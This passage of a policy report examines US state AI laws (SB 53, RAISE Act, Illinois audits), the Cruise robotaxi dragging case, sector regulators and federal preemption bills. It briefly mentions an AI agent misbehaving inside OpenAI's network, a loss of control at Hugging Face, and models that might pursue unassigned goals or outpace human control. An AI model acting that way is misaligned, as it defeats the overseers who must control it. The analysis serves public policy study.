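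A developer that fails to meet the federal standard it has chosen still breaks California law. Because the standard can come from a guidance document, the state could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. Suppose the Commerce Department published guidance asking for reports of the same incidents within three days, with no penalty for lateness. A large developer that had chosen that guidance as its standard in California and reported after a week could face a state fine of up to $1 million.

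This arrangement avoids duplicate reports without preventing the state from acting. If the federal standard became too weak or disappeared, the office would have to withdraw its approval, and the state's own rules would apply again. New Jersey's chemical security rules similarly remained in force when the federal programme lapsed in 2023. However, the arrangement needs a federal standard that state officials can read. The White House's framework for testing cyber capabilities probably could not qualify, because it is secret and does not cover incidents.

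California's arrangement for accepting federal compliance covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish frameworks and transparency reports. New York's has the same limit and also requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. Illinois's agency can accept federal compliance in place of the whole state act, but only if the federal rules also require equivalent independent audits.

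### California's plan and its suit against OpenAI

In November 2026, Newsom went to Washington to present an 85-page plan for further AI regulation, which he had commissioned two months earlier. The plan would extend disclosure rules to losses of control like the one at Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*. That would close the most obvious gap in SB 53, since a state learns little about near misses if developers have to report only disasters.

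The plan also covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors and might outpace human control. It considers whether a "kill switch" could shut down a model that pursued goals nobody had given it, and how to make sure auditors assess risks accurately instead of treating audits as a formality.

These proposals would require more technical knowledge than anything in SB 53. An official with a kill switch would need to know when to use it. Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department showed that this can be hard even for a government with an intelligence service. Newsom called the plan a template for federal rules and appeared with several leading AI academics. He is a likely candidate for president in 2028 and had a political interest in looking better prepared than the Trump administration. The plan isn't law, and the legislature may not adopt all of it.

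In the same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. He alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and he cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence. The state still has to prove these accusations in court.

The suit shows that a state can respond even when an incident falls below its reporting threshold. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a large developer that makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk or violates its own framework, even if no one has been hurt. California also has general laws against misleading the public. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, which the Office of Emergency Services can't demand under SB 53. But lawsuits are slow, and this one began four months after the attack.

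### Can a state judge a developer's safety work?

SB 53 doesn't set a particular standard for what developers disclose, as a California State Assembly analysis noted. That is why xAI could satisfy the law with the thin framework that Bullock criticised.

New York may be able to fix this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks required by the two states as identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Combined with the office's power to write rules, New York's wording could support a demand for a better framework. Bullock accepts that New York has some power here but, citing practical and constitutional limits, doubts that a financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously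 as the Commerce Department could.

He thinks Illinois's audit provisions are well designed, but he criticises the state for lacking both detailed rules for auditors and the capacity to run a complex technical programme for companies based elsewhere. Even at its best, he writes, the state government has only a small fraction of the federal government's capacity for such work.

The Illinois act contains some safeguards for audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have worked with people who understand the safety of frontier models, and must get access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. A developer that fails to obtain an audit is subject to the same fines as one that fails to report an incident.

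These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient. Megan Stokes of CCIA, the technology trade group, raises the more basic problem that nobody has done this kind of audit before. She questions what training the auditors would have and how they would protect trade secrets. To protect those secrets, the act lets developers restrict copying and require auditors to work on their premises. It is less helpful on training because it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which may not exist for frontier AI by 2028.

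Stokes also fears that people will treat an audit as a seal of approval, and the wording of the act gives her some support. Its sponsor, state representative Daniel Didech, told Capitol News Illinois that outsiders need to review developers because the companies both write their safety plans and decide whether the plans are sufficient. But the audit mainly checks whether a developer has complied with the act and its own framework, so an auditor could find that a company had faithfully followed a weak plan. The state would have trouble spotting the weakness itself, because the act entitles the agency and the attorney general only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

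Bullock is therefore right that Illinois has not created the kind of technical audit regime he wants. Still, the state has made compulsory what companies only promised in the White House accord. From 2028, Illinois can fine a large developer for not having an audit, and anyone will be able to read at least a redacted version of the report. Publishing the first reports will make it easier to tell if they are useless.

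The states have had more success as lawmakers than as evaluators. Before SB 53, the largest developers published frameworks voluntarily and could abandon them without breaking any law. SB 53 required them to publish their frameworks and made the promises in them enforceable. California passed it before the release of Mythos persuaded many people in Washington that frontier models were a security problem. Bullock himself points out that the federal draft he analysed took some of its transparency provisions almost verbatim from SB 53. Congress could add federal staff and rulemaking powers to a text that California had already tried out.

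However, federal drafters who copy the states should look closely at the definitions. A federal law that required reports of stolen model weights only when someone was hurt would waste the government's main advantage, its ability to work out who stole the weights and what the thieves might do with them.

Some state leaders would like Congress to take over part of the work. Didech says a robust federal law on catastrophic risk would be better than 50 different state laws, but that federal inaction left the states with no choice. Pritzker has asked the incoming Democratic Congress for federal requirements on risk assessment, testing and monitoring, provided they build on what Illinois and other states have done and don't override it.

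## Sector regulators: self-driving cars, medicine and banking

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois regulate the company that builds a model. An older approach regulates whoever uses the model, through the agency that already oversees their industry. Fu and Phillips-Robins count self-driving cars among the uses of AI where states have traditional advantages in making policy. Cars are a good test of this view because a state regulator has already had to decide whether an AI system was too dangerous to stay on the road. Medicine and banking are harder cases because a hospital or bank often gets its AI from another company.

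### Two governments and one car

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, sets design standards for cars and oversees recalls, while the states license drivers and write traffic laws. This division made sense when every driver was a person. In a driverless car, the software that drives is part of the vehicle, so both the federal government and the states have a claim to regulate it.

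NHTSA had no standard for how well self-driving software should drive, but in June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes. Under the version of the order in force in 2023, a company had one day to report certain crashes and had to update the report on the tenth day. On the form, the company was to give a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash.

California went further and required permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides who may test and deploy driverless cars, and its Public Utilities Commission regulates robotaxi services. On 10 August 2023, the commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, run driverless taxis in San Francisco around the clock. Residents and city organisations had complained that the cars held up traffic and delayed emergency crews, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in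 California*. Soon after the approval, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city because of two incidents, including a collision with a fire engine.

### What Cruise told its regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her. It stopped, failed to detect that she was underneath, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

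Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with its regulators. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. But Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their taxi for the first collision. The staff who briefed officials planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions about it, so they didn't mention the dragging themselves.

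The plan failed at the meeting with NHTSA. The internet connection was poor, and the employee showing the video paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed.

Accounts of the DMV meeting differ. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says the footage shown there ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present said they had shown the whole video, one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of the computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full video, but that officials may have missed the end because the connection failed or because they looked away in shock. The firm didn't interview any regulators, so its account is largely Cruise's side. It still includes some evidence that hurts Cruise, such as a second-hand report that an employee said "we dodged a bullet" after the meeting.

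| Agency | How it learned of the dragging | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | Full video and discussion on 3 October, according to Cruise employees | Had no say over Cruise's permits |
| NHTSA | Received the full video on 3 October, after the meeting | Penalised Cruise in September 2024 |
| California DMV | From another agency, then from the full video on 13 October | Suspended permits on 24 October |
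| California Public Utilities Commission | Declined an offer to see the video, according to Cruise employees | Ordered Cruise on 1 December to show why it should not face sanctions |

The DMV did not name the agency that told it about the dragging. On 10 October, it asked Cruise for the full video. Three days later, Cruise played it a different recording that left out the camera angles showing the dragging most clearly. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video that day.

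The DMV could find out about the dragging independently because the crash happened on a public street, where police and firefighters responded. Regulators have no such witnesses when an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's network, as OpenAI's did in May 2026.

### The suspension

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits because it judged the cars unsafe and found that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension took effect immediately and had no set end date. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

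Before the DMV would consider restoring Cruise's permits, the company had to explain the cause of the crash, show how it had tested any changes, and say why it had not shared complete data at first. This power is useful to a regulator with few AI engineers because the company has to produce the evidence, so the regulator doesn't have to find the fault in the software. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar power.

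Within days, Cruise grounded its driverless cars across the country (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). A month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. California's order applied only within the state, but a company that has lost its permits in its home city will struggle to reassure passengers in Texas. People who worry about one state setting national policy could reasonably cite this case, though the state was responding to an injury on its own streets.

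NHTSA had the full video ten days before the DMV did, but it was slower to punish Cruise. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports of 3 and 11 October and added it only on 3 November. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and to report regularly to NHTSA for two years on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures.

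In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would also pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. At least for the federal report, that conclusion is hard to reconcile with Cruise's later admission.

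Cruise filed its first report on time but omitted the most important fact. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines for reporting AI incidents could produce prompt reports with the same flaw. NHTSA had a video to compare with Cruise's report, but the state AI offices may have no comparable evidence.

### New rules for driverless cars in 2026

California rewrote its rules for self-driving vehicles in April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also write a "safety case", a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

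The test miles will reveal common faults but probably not rare ones. Cruise said the October crash was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. At that rate, the 100,000 miles of testing that California now requires would have about a 2 per cent chance of including such an injury. The safety case therefore has to address rare failures, and DMV staff need to be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one. State officials have the same difficulty judging frontier developers' safety frameworks.

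Other parts of the rules draw on local officials' knowledge. If firefighters need driverless cars away from a gas leak, for example, local emergency officials can now send an electronic order to clear the area, and companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. Police can issue notices to companies whose cars break traffic laws. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, or the places, speeds and weather in which its cars operate. In August 2023 it asked Cruise to cut its fleet, and it can now order a company to do so.

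The new rules don't change the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). A robotaxi company may still have to satisfy two state agencies as well as NHTSA.

The federal changes mostly remove design rules that assume a human driver. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars without manual controls, which would still have to stop within the existing distances. The same day, it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). By November, it had also proposed dropping the requirement for manual turn signals in driverless cars (Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*).

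In July, NHTSA (2026) gave the robotaxi company Zoox a two-year exemption from parts of eight design standards, allowing it to deploy up to 2,500 cars a year. The exemption also lets NHTSA issue authorisations for how the cars operate and update them as the technology matures, which moves the agency closer to the work that states do. But Zoox still needs state permits, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

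NHTSA has only begun to develop performance standards for the driving software. NHTSA's *Cutting Red Tape* says the standards must meet the strict requirements for objectivity in federal vehicle safety law. According to a summary of the planned rule on the Office of Management and Budget's website, the tests must also be practicable and repeatable. Writing a repeatable test for every situation in which someone might be lying under a car is much harder than measuring a stopping distance. NHTSA is helping to fund a three-year, $5 million research project to gather the data.

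Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wants to limit state law without waiting for the standards. On 22 July, he asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state rules, along with compulsory safety management systems and national data sharing, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Depending on how Congress wrote the programme, participating companies might escape California's safety case requirement before a federal performance test existed to replace it.

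### Medical devices and Riegel

In medicine, the sector regulator is itself a federal agency, the FDA, which employs thousands of scientists. Fu and Phillips-Robins call it the global gold standard for evaluating medicines. An AI program counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, so the FDA has reviewed many programs that look for tumours or other signs of illness in scans.

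How closely the FDA reviews a medical device depends largely on the device's risk and on what is already on the market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective. A maker can often avoid premarket approval by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most AI devices have taken this shorter route. In the 1990s, the Supreme Court said the FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 hours on a claim of equivalence.

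The size of the FDA's staff is a poor guide to how closely the agency has examined a particular AI device. A scientist skilled at judging drug trials may know little about machine learning. In 2020, the agency created a Digital Health Center of Excellence to bring more machine learning knowledge into its reviews.

The type of review also affects whether patients can sue. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 barred states from imposing safety requirements different from the federal ones. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst inside a patient's artery. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that he could not sue under state law over the catheter's design or labelling, because the FDA had given it premarket approval. A jury that found the design unsafe would in effect have added a state requirement to the federal one. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's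 rules and state law provides a remedy.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), however, the Court had allowed state claims over a pacemaker that reached the market through the equivalence route. Because most AI devices take that route, *Riegel* gives their makers much less protection than it gave Medtronic. Congress could follow a similar principle for frontier models and protect a developer from state lawsuits only if federal evaluators had examined the model thoroughly, which would require more than a voluntary test of its hacking ability.

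The FDA would also have trouble with a device built on a general-purpose model. It can ask the device's maker for clinical evidence, but the maker may not know how another company trained the model. That company may also replace the model after the FDA's review. Since 2022, the FDA has had explicit legal power to approve a maker's planned changes in advance, but a maker can't plan for changes that its supplier hasn't announced.

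A general chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because people ask it about chest pain, so the FDA may never review its answers. State medical boards can discipline a doctor who relies on a bad answer, but they can't do much for a patient who acts on one without ever seeing a doctor.

### Banks and models that find software flaws

A rule on how banks use AI would not protect them from thieves who use it. A thief could use a model like Anthropic's Mythos to find a flaw in a bank's software even if the bank had banned AI from its offices.

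The Treasury led much of the federal response in 2026, although it had done little on AI policy before. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice President JD Vance questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about model security shortly before Anthropic's Mythos came out. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve held a hurried meeting with bank executives on the day Anthropic announced the model. Bessent called its abilities a "step function change" and reportedly pressed for faster action to protect the financial system.

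The Treasury also worked with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal and state financial regulators, to bring banks, technology firms and regulators together to discuss AI. These meetings could spread a warning quickly, but a bank can't install a patch that its software supplier hasn't written. Hospitals and power companies may also use the same faulty program. The clearinghouse that the Treasury leads under the June order is meant to coordinate such repairs across industries.

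Bank supervisors can inspect a bank's defences, ask how quickly it fixes known flaws and make it improve. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal supervisors can also examine some of the companies that provide services to banks. These might include a developer whose model answers a bank's customers, at least for that service. The Act wouldn't give supervisors access to a developer just because a thief had used its model.

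New York's Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to maintain cybersecurity programmes since 2017 and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. In October 2024, it explained how those rules applied to AI, including attacks that use AI. The department will also house the state's RAISE Act office from 2027. If the two teams share information, they may be able to connect an odd attack on a bank with an incident that an AI developer has reported. Few other sector regulators will have staff working on both their own sector and AI developers.

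### One model in many industries

California could deal with Cruise directly because the same company developed the driving software and operated the taxis. When the DMV took away its permits, Cruise had the expertise and a strong incentive to explain and repair the software. When a hospital or bank licenses a general-purpose model, its regulator can tell it to stop using the model, but the developer has many other customers and may not answer the regulator's questions.

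Separate regulators may also repeat each other's work, since, as Fu and Phillips-Robins point out, a developer can offer many products based on the same model. As a hypothetical example, suppose it costs $2 million to test a model's general abilities and another $500,000 to test how it works in one industry. If eight regulators each ran both tests, they would spend $20 million. If they shared the general test, they would spend $6 million and need far fewer expert evaluators.

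The shared test is a good argument for a central office, but it can't replace the other tests. Cruise's taxi hurt the pedestrian a second time by pulling over, which is usually sensible after a collision. The software might have got full marks on a general test of whether it could pull over safely. Someone also had to ask what the car would do with a person underneath it, and people who investigate road accidents are more likely to think of that than people who test chatbots.

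Sector regulators can also spot dangers that nobody thought to test for, if they share what they see. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares and smoke. NHTSA could compare incidents involving several companies, while a fire chief might have treated one blocked ambulance as bad luck. Regulators need to make similar comparisons across industries for general-purpose models.

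## Attempts to displace state law by executive order and by statute

California could ground Cruise's taxis, and three states could regulate frontier developers, because no federal law stopped them. President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order in December 2025, and members of Congress have since drafted bills that would override some of them. By the end of November 2026, the Justice Department had not won a ruling against a state AI law under the order, and Congress had passed none of the bills. Congress has broad power to displace state law on national security grounds, but the President has much less power to do so alone.

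### Executive Order 14365 and Colorado's law

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, five months after the Senate refused to suspend state AI laws by statute. Its stated concern, according to a National Governors Association summary, was that a patchwork of state laws could burden companies, affect interstate commerce and slow innovation. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) notes that Trump has also argued that heavy regulation would help the country's foreign enemies.

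The order directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme. The order did not cancel any state law itself, and it directed White House officials to draft a proposal for Congress, which suggests the administration knew the order would not be enough.

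The threat to withhold money is legally doubtful. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress hold back some highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, but said such conditions must be clear and related to the grant's purpose. Congress created the broadband programme in 2021 without mentioning AI laws. A state that lost money could argue that the President had added the condition himself.

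In NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*, five associations of state and local officials objected to the uncertainty over funding but did not ask Washington to stay out. NASCIO, which represents the states' chief information officers, said in January that it would prefer a collaborative model, perhaps with a federal floor, according to Route Fifty's *AI preemption ‘top of mind’ for state, local tech leaders* (2026).

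Colorado could have been the first real test of the administration's legal theories. Its AI Act of 2024 aimed to stop software from discriminating against people who applied for jobs, homes or loans. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, but the legislature rewrote the act before any court ruled, and Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

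The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without having to prove its case. It is hard to say how much the suits contributed, because Polis had signed the original act with reservations and the legislature had already postponed it. The dispute also had little to do with national security, because it concerned bias in systems such as mortgage programs rather than AI that could help someone make a nerve agent.

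Utah's proposed AI Transparency Act, by the Republican Doug Fiefia, dealt more directly with frontier risk. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. This letter to a friendly politician may have achieved more than the task force. Fiefia nonetheless unseated a state senator in June, with 69.5 per cent of the primary vote.

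The order also sought to displace state law through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. On 1 July 2026, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". By then, Colorado had replaced the act.

That sentence is close to a truism, since any state law gives way where it conflicts with a valid federal one. It is harder to find such a conflict. The executive order had suggested that a state might force a developer to alter a model's truthful answers and so deceive its customers in violation of federal law. But a law requiring a developer to publish a safety framework does not require any change to the model's answers.

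EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". This is slightly too broad, because an agency can displace state law with a regulation if Congress has given it the power to write one. But a policy statement isn't a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration when the agency simply asserted that its approval of drug labels blocked lawsuits under state law.

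### What the President can do alone

Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote four days after Trump signed the order that a president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The text of the Constitution supports him, because the Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal laws and treaties priority over state law but doesn't mention executive orders. An order can still bind people if it rests on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the President.

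National security doesn't fill that gap by itself. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over the steel mills because a strike would have cut off material for weapons. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that he could not do this without authorization from Congress. The case was about private property, not state law, but the ruling makes it hard to argue that military need lets a president legislate.

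Foreign affairs are a partial exception. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Court struck down an Oregon law that stopped people in communist countries from inheriting property unless their governments met certain conditions. The Court did not rely on any federal statute or treaty, and the federal government had said that the law did not unduly interfere with its diplomacy. The justices were troubled that Oregon's courts had begun to pass judgment on foreign governments.

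*Zschernig* is the nearest the Court has come to saying that some subjects belong to the federal government even when it has not acted on them. The Court has hardly used the doctrine since, but the federal appeals court that covers California used it in 2012 to strike down a state law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide.

*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) had a stronger legal basis. Massachusetts had restricted its purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Three months later, Congress gave the President flexible power to impose and lift sanctions on the country. A unanimous Court held that the state law interfered with that power, because the President could not offer to relax pressure that Massachusetts was still applying. A state that banned its AI developers from serving a particular country might lose for the same reason.

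The most awkward precedent for the states is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California had required insurers to disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors could claim on them. The President had reached an agreement with Germany to settle such claims through a fund. The agreement did not mention displacing state law, and the Senate had not ratified it. The Court still ruled 5–4 against California, allowing an executive agreement to displace a state law that mainly required companies to disclose information.

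Suppose the President agreed with Britain that frontier developers would report incidents only to national governments, to reduce the risk of leaks. A developer could cite *Garamendi* as a reason not to report to New York, but it would have a hard case. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court described the President's power to override state law through executive agreements as narrow and based on a long practice of settling claims with other countries. It refused to let President George W. Bush override Texas's rules on criminal appeals, even though he was trying to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

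The existing state laws on frontier models don't require judgments about foreign governments, and they apply the same requirements to every developer that meets their thresholds. They also let developers redact security information. A court is therefore unlikely to strike them down on foreign-affairs grounds unless the President makes an agreement that they would clearly undermine. Even in nuclear power, Minnesota lost its case because of a federal statute, the Atomic Energy Act.

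### Pigs and training runs

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, thinks the Constitution leaves less room for the states. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, he argues that threats such as bioweapons place frontier models exclusively under federal authority, and that federal inaction can't give states permission to regulate a national problem. He also argues that because states are equal, a large state may not use its market to govern people elsewhere.

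His obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, wherever the farm is. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from outside the state, so the law mostly affects farmers elsewhere. Producers argued that it would force changes throughout the industry and raise farm costs by about 9 per cent. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge by five votes to four, and no justice accepted a general rule against state laws that control business practices in other states.

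Frazier replies that model training differs from pig farming. A farmer can build new pens for the pigs sold in California and keep the old ones for the rest. Training a second frontier model for California would cost about a billion dollars, and no developer could run 50 separate training programmes. Whatever California requires would therefore end up in the model that Texans use.

He is right about the cost, but the pork producers made a similar argument, and the difference between pigs and models is one of degree. The producers said that separating California's pork was impractical because a single pig passes through several companies, and the Court had to assume that their factual claims were true.

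Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), judges may still strike down a state law that treats everyone equally if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Six justices in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) wanted to keep some version of that test. If a state ordered developers to train their models in an unusual way, Frazier would have a serious argument under that test.

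The burden depends on what each state requires. To use invented figures, if each of 50 states required its own $1 billion training run, developers would pay $50 billion per model. If each required a slightly different safety report that cost $100,000 to adapt, they would pay $5 million. California, New York and Illinois require roughly this kind of report. Frazier's argument is therefore much stronger against laws that a state might pass than against the laws these three have passed.

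His other claims are weaker. The Supreme Court has applied the principle of equality among the states mainly to limit how differently Congress may treat them, not to stop a populous state from influencing a market. If congressional inaction barred states from addressing national problems, the usual rule that state law stands until federal law displaces it would mean very little.

Butler was answering the President and the FTC, not Frazier, and he does not deny that Congress could displace state law. Keith reports that Butler said at a panel in December that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in a national law. Ordinary conflict preemption could then resolve direct conflicts between state laws and the national one. Frazier also wants Congress to act, but he wants it to regulate AI development uniformly and leave the uses of AI to the states.

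In an earlier pork case, *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse. The ruling covered federally inspected slaughterhouses, because a federal statute barred states from adding to the rules for them. Both California laws restricted what shops could sell in order to change what happened to pigs. The important difference was that Congress had passed no statute on the subject of the ban that survived, which covered meat from crated pigs.

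### Four designs for a federal statute

Congress is also limited in how it can displace state law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A valid preemption clause must be part of a law that regulates private actors. The Court accepted that a law can do so by giving companies a right to be free of state rules, as Congress did for airline fares.

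That distinction mattered for the first serious attempt to override state AI laws, a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. According to Bullock, it would have replaced AI-specific state laws with essentially nothing. Critics could argue that it simply gave orders to the states, and defenders that it gave developers a right to operate without state rules. No court had to decide between these readings, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

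Later proposals offered federal rules in exchange:

| | Moratorium, 2025 | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Revision outlined in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states would lose | Most laws written specifically for AI | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | Power to place "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas | Only laws less protective than the federal one |
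| For how long | 10 years | 3 years | No end date | Full text not released |
| New federal duties | None | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Wider incident reports; disclosure and audits for AI that helps build AI |
| Who would run it | Nobody | CAISI, outside NIST, with $100m a year and power to write rules | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the rules and licenses verifiers | Full text not released |
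| Result by December 2026 | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 | Released as a discussion draft | Introduced on 23 July | Summary published on 19 November |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the bill would also put existing federal AI programmes into law. Its 45 sections covered subjects as varied as school lessons and liquid cooling.

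The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have rebuilt CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. This section, the draft's most important for the question of federal expertise, would have given CAISI $100 million a year, nearly seven times its present budget and more than the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks a full programme needs. It would have required CAISI to evaluate American and foreign models and to work with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies on security guidelines. CAISI would also have licensed private auditors, which the draft called independent verification organisations.

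Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock found two gaps in the federal rules. Employees who warned the government about a serious danger would have had no protection unless someone had broken a federal law, and a developer that hired an auditor and opened its files might not have had to act on the auditor's recommendations.

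### The meaning of "specifically regulating"

The sharpest legal argument was over the wording of the draft's ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defined development broadly to include setting the aims of training, changing a model's weights, and deciding before release whether the model was safe enough.

Read narrowly, the ban would have covered little more than the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, the kind of trade Bullock would accept. He doubts a court would have read it that way.

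No existing preemption statute uses the phrase, so judges would have had to compare it with similar ones. Congress has sometimes displaced every state law "relating to" a subject, which can include laws that barely touch it. The federal law on junk email is narrower. It displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a judge can begin with the state law's text. "Specifically" falls between the two. Bullock expects judges to ask what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did when it treated California's ban on selling certain pork as a command to slaughterhouses.

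Suppose a state required companies to keep their chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. The law would mention only the finished chatbot. It would probably survive if a company could comply by adding a filter after release, but if retraining the model were the only reliable method, a judge might decide that the state was regulating development. The outcome could change as engineers found better filters.

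Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden Colorado's new law, a California law on disclosing training data, and parts of a Texas AI law. The Texas law forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, and few members of Congress would want to explain a vote against that ban.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. They warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. A small state might drop a law rather than pay for years of litigation over two undefined words, so a company would not have to win every case.

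### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but classifies a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with $100 million in sales and $2 billion in training costs would qualify, although it would fall below the states' annual revenue threshold of $500 million.

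Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow them. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, which Illinois's auditors don't have to do. It would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

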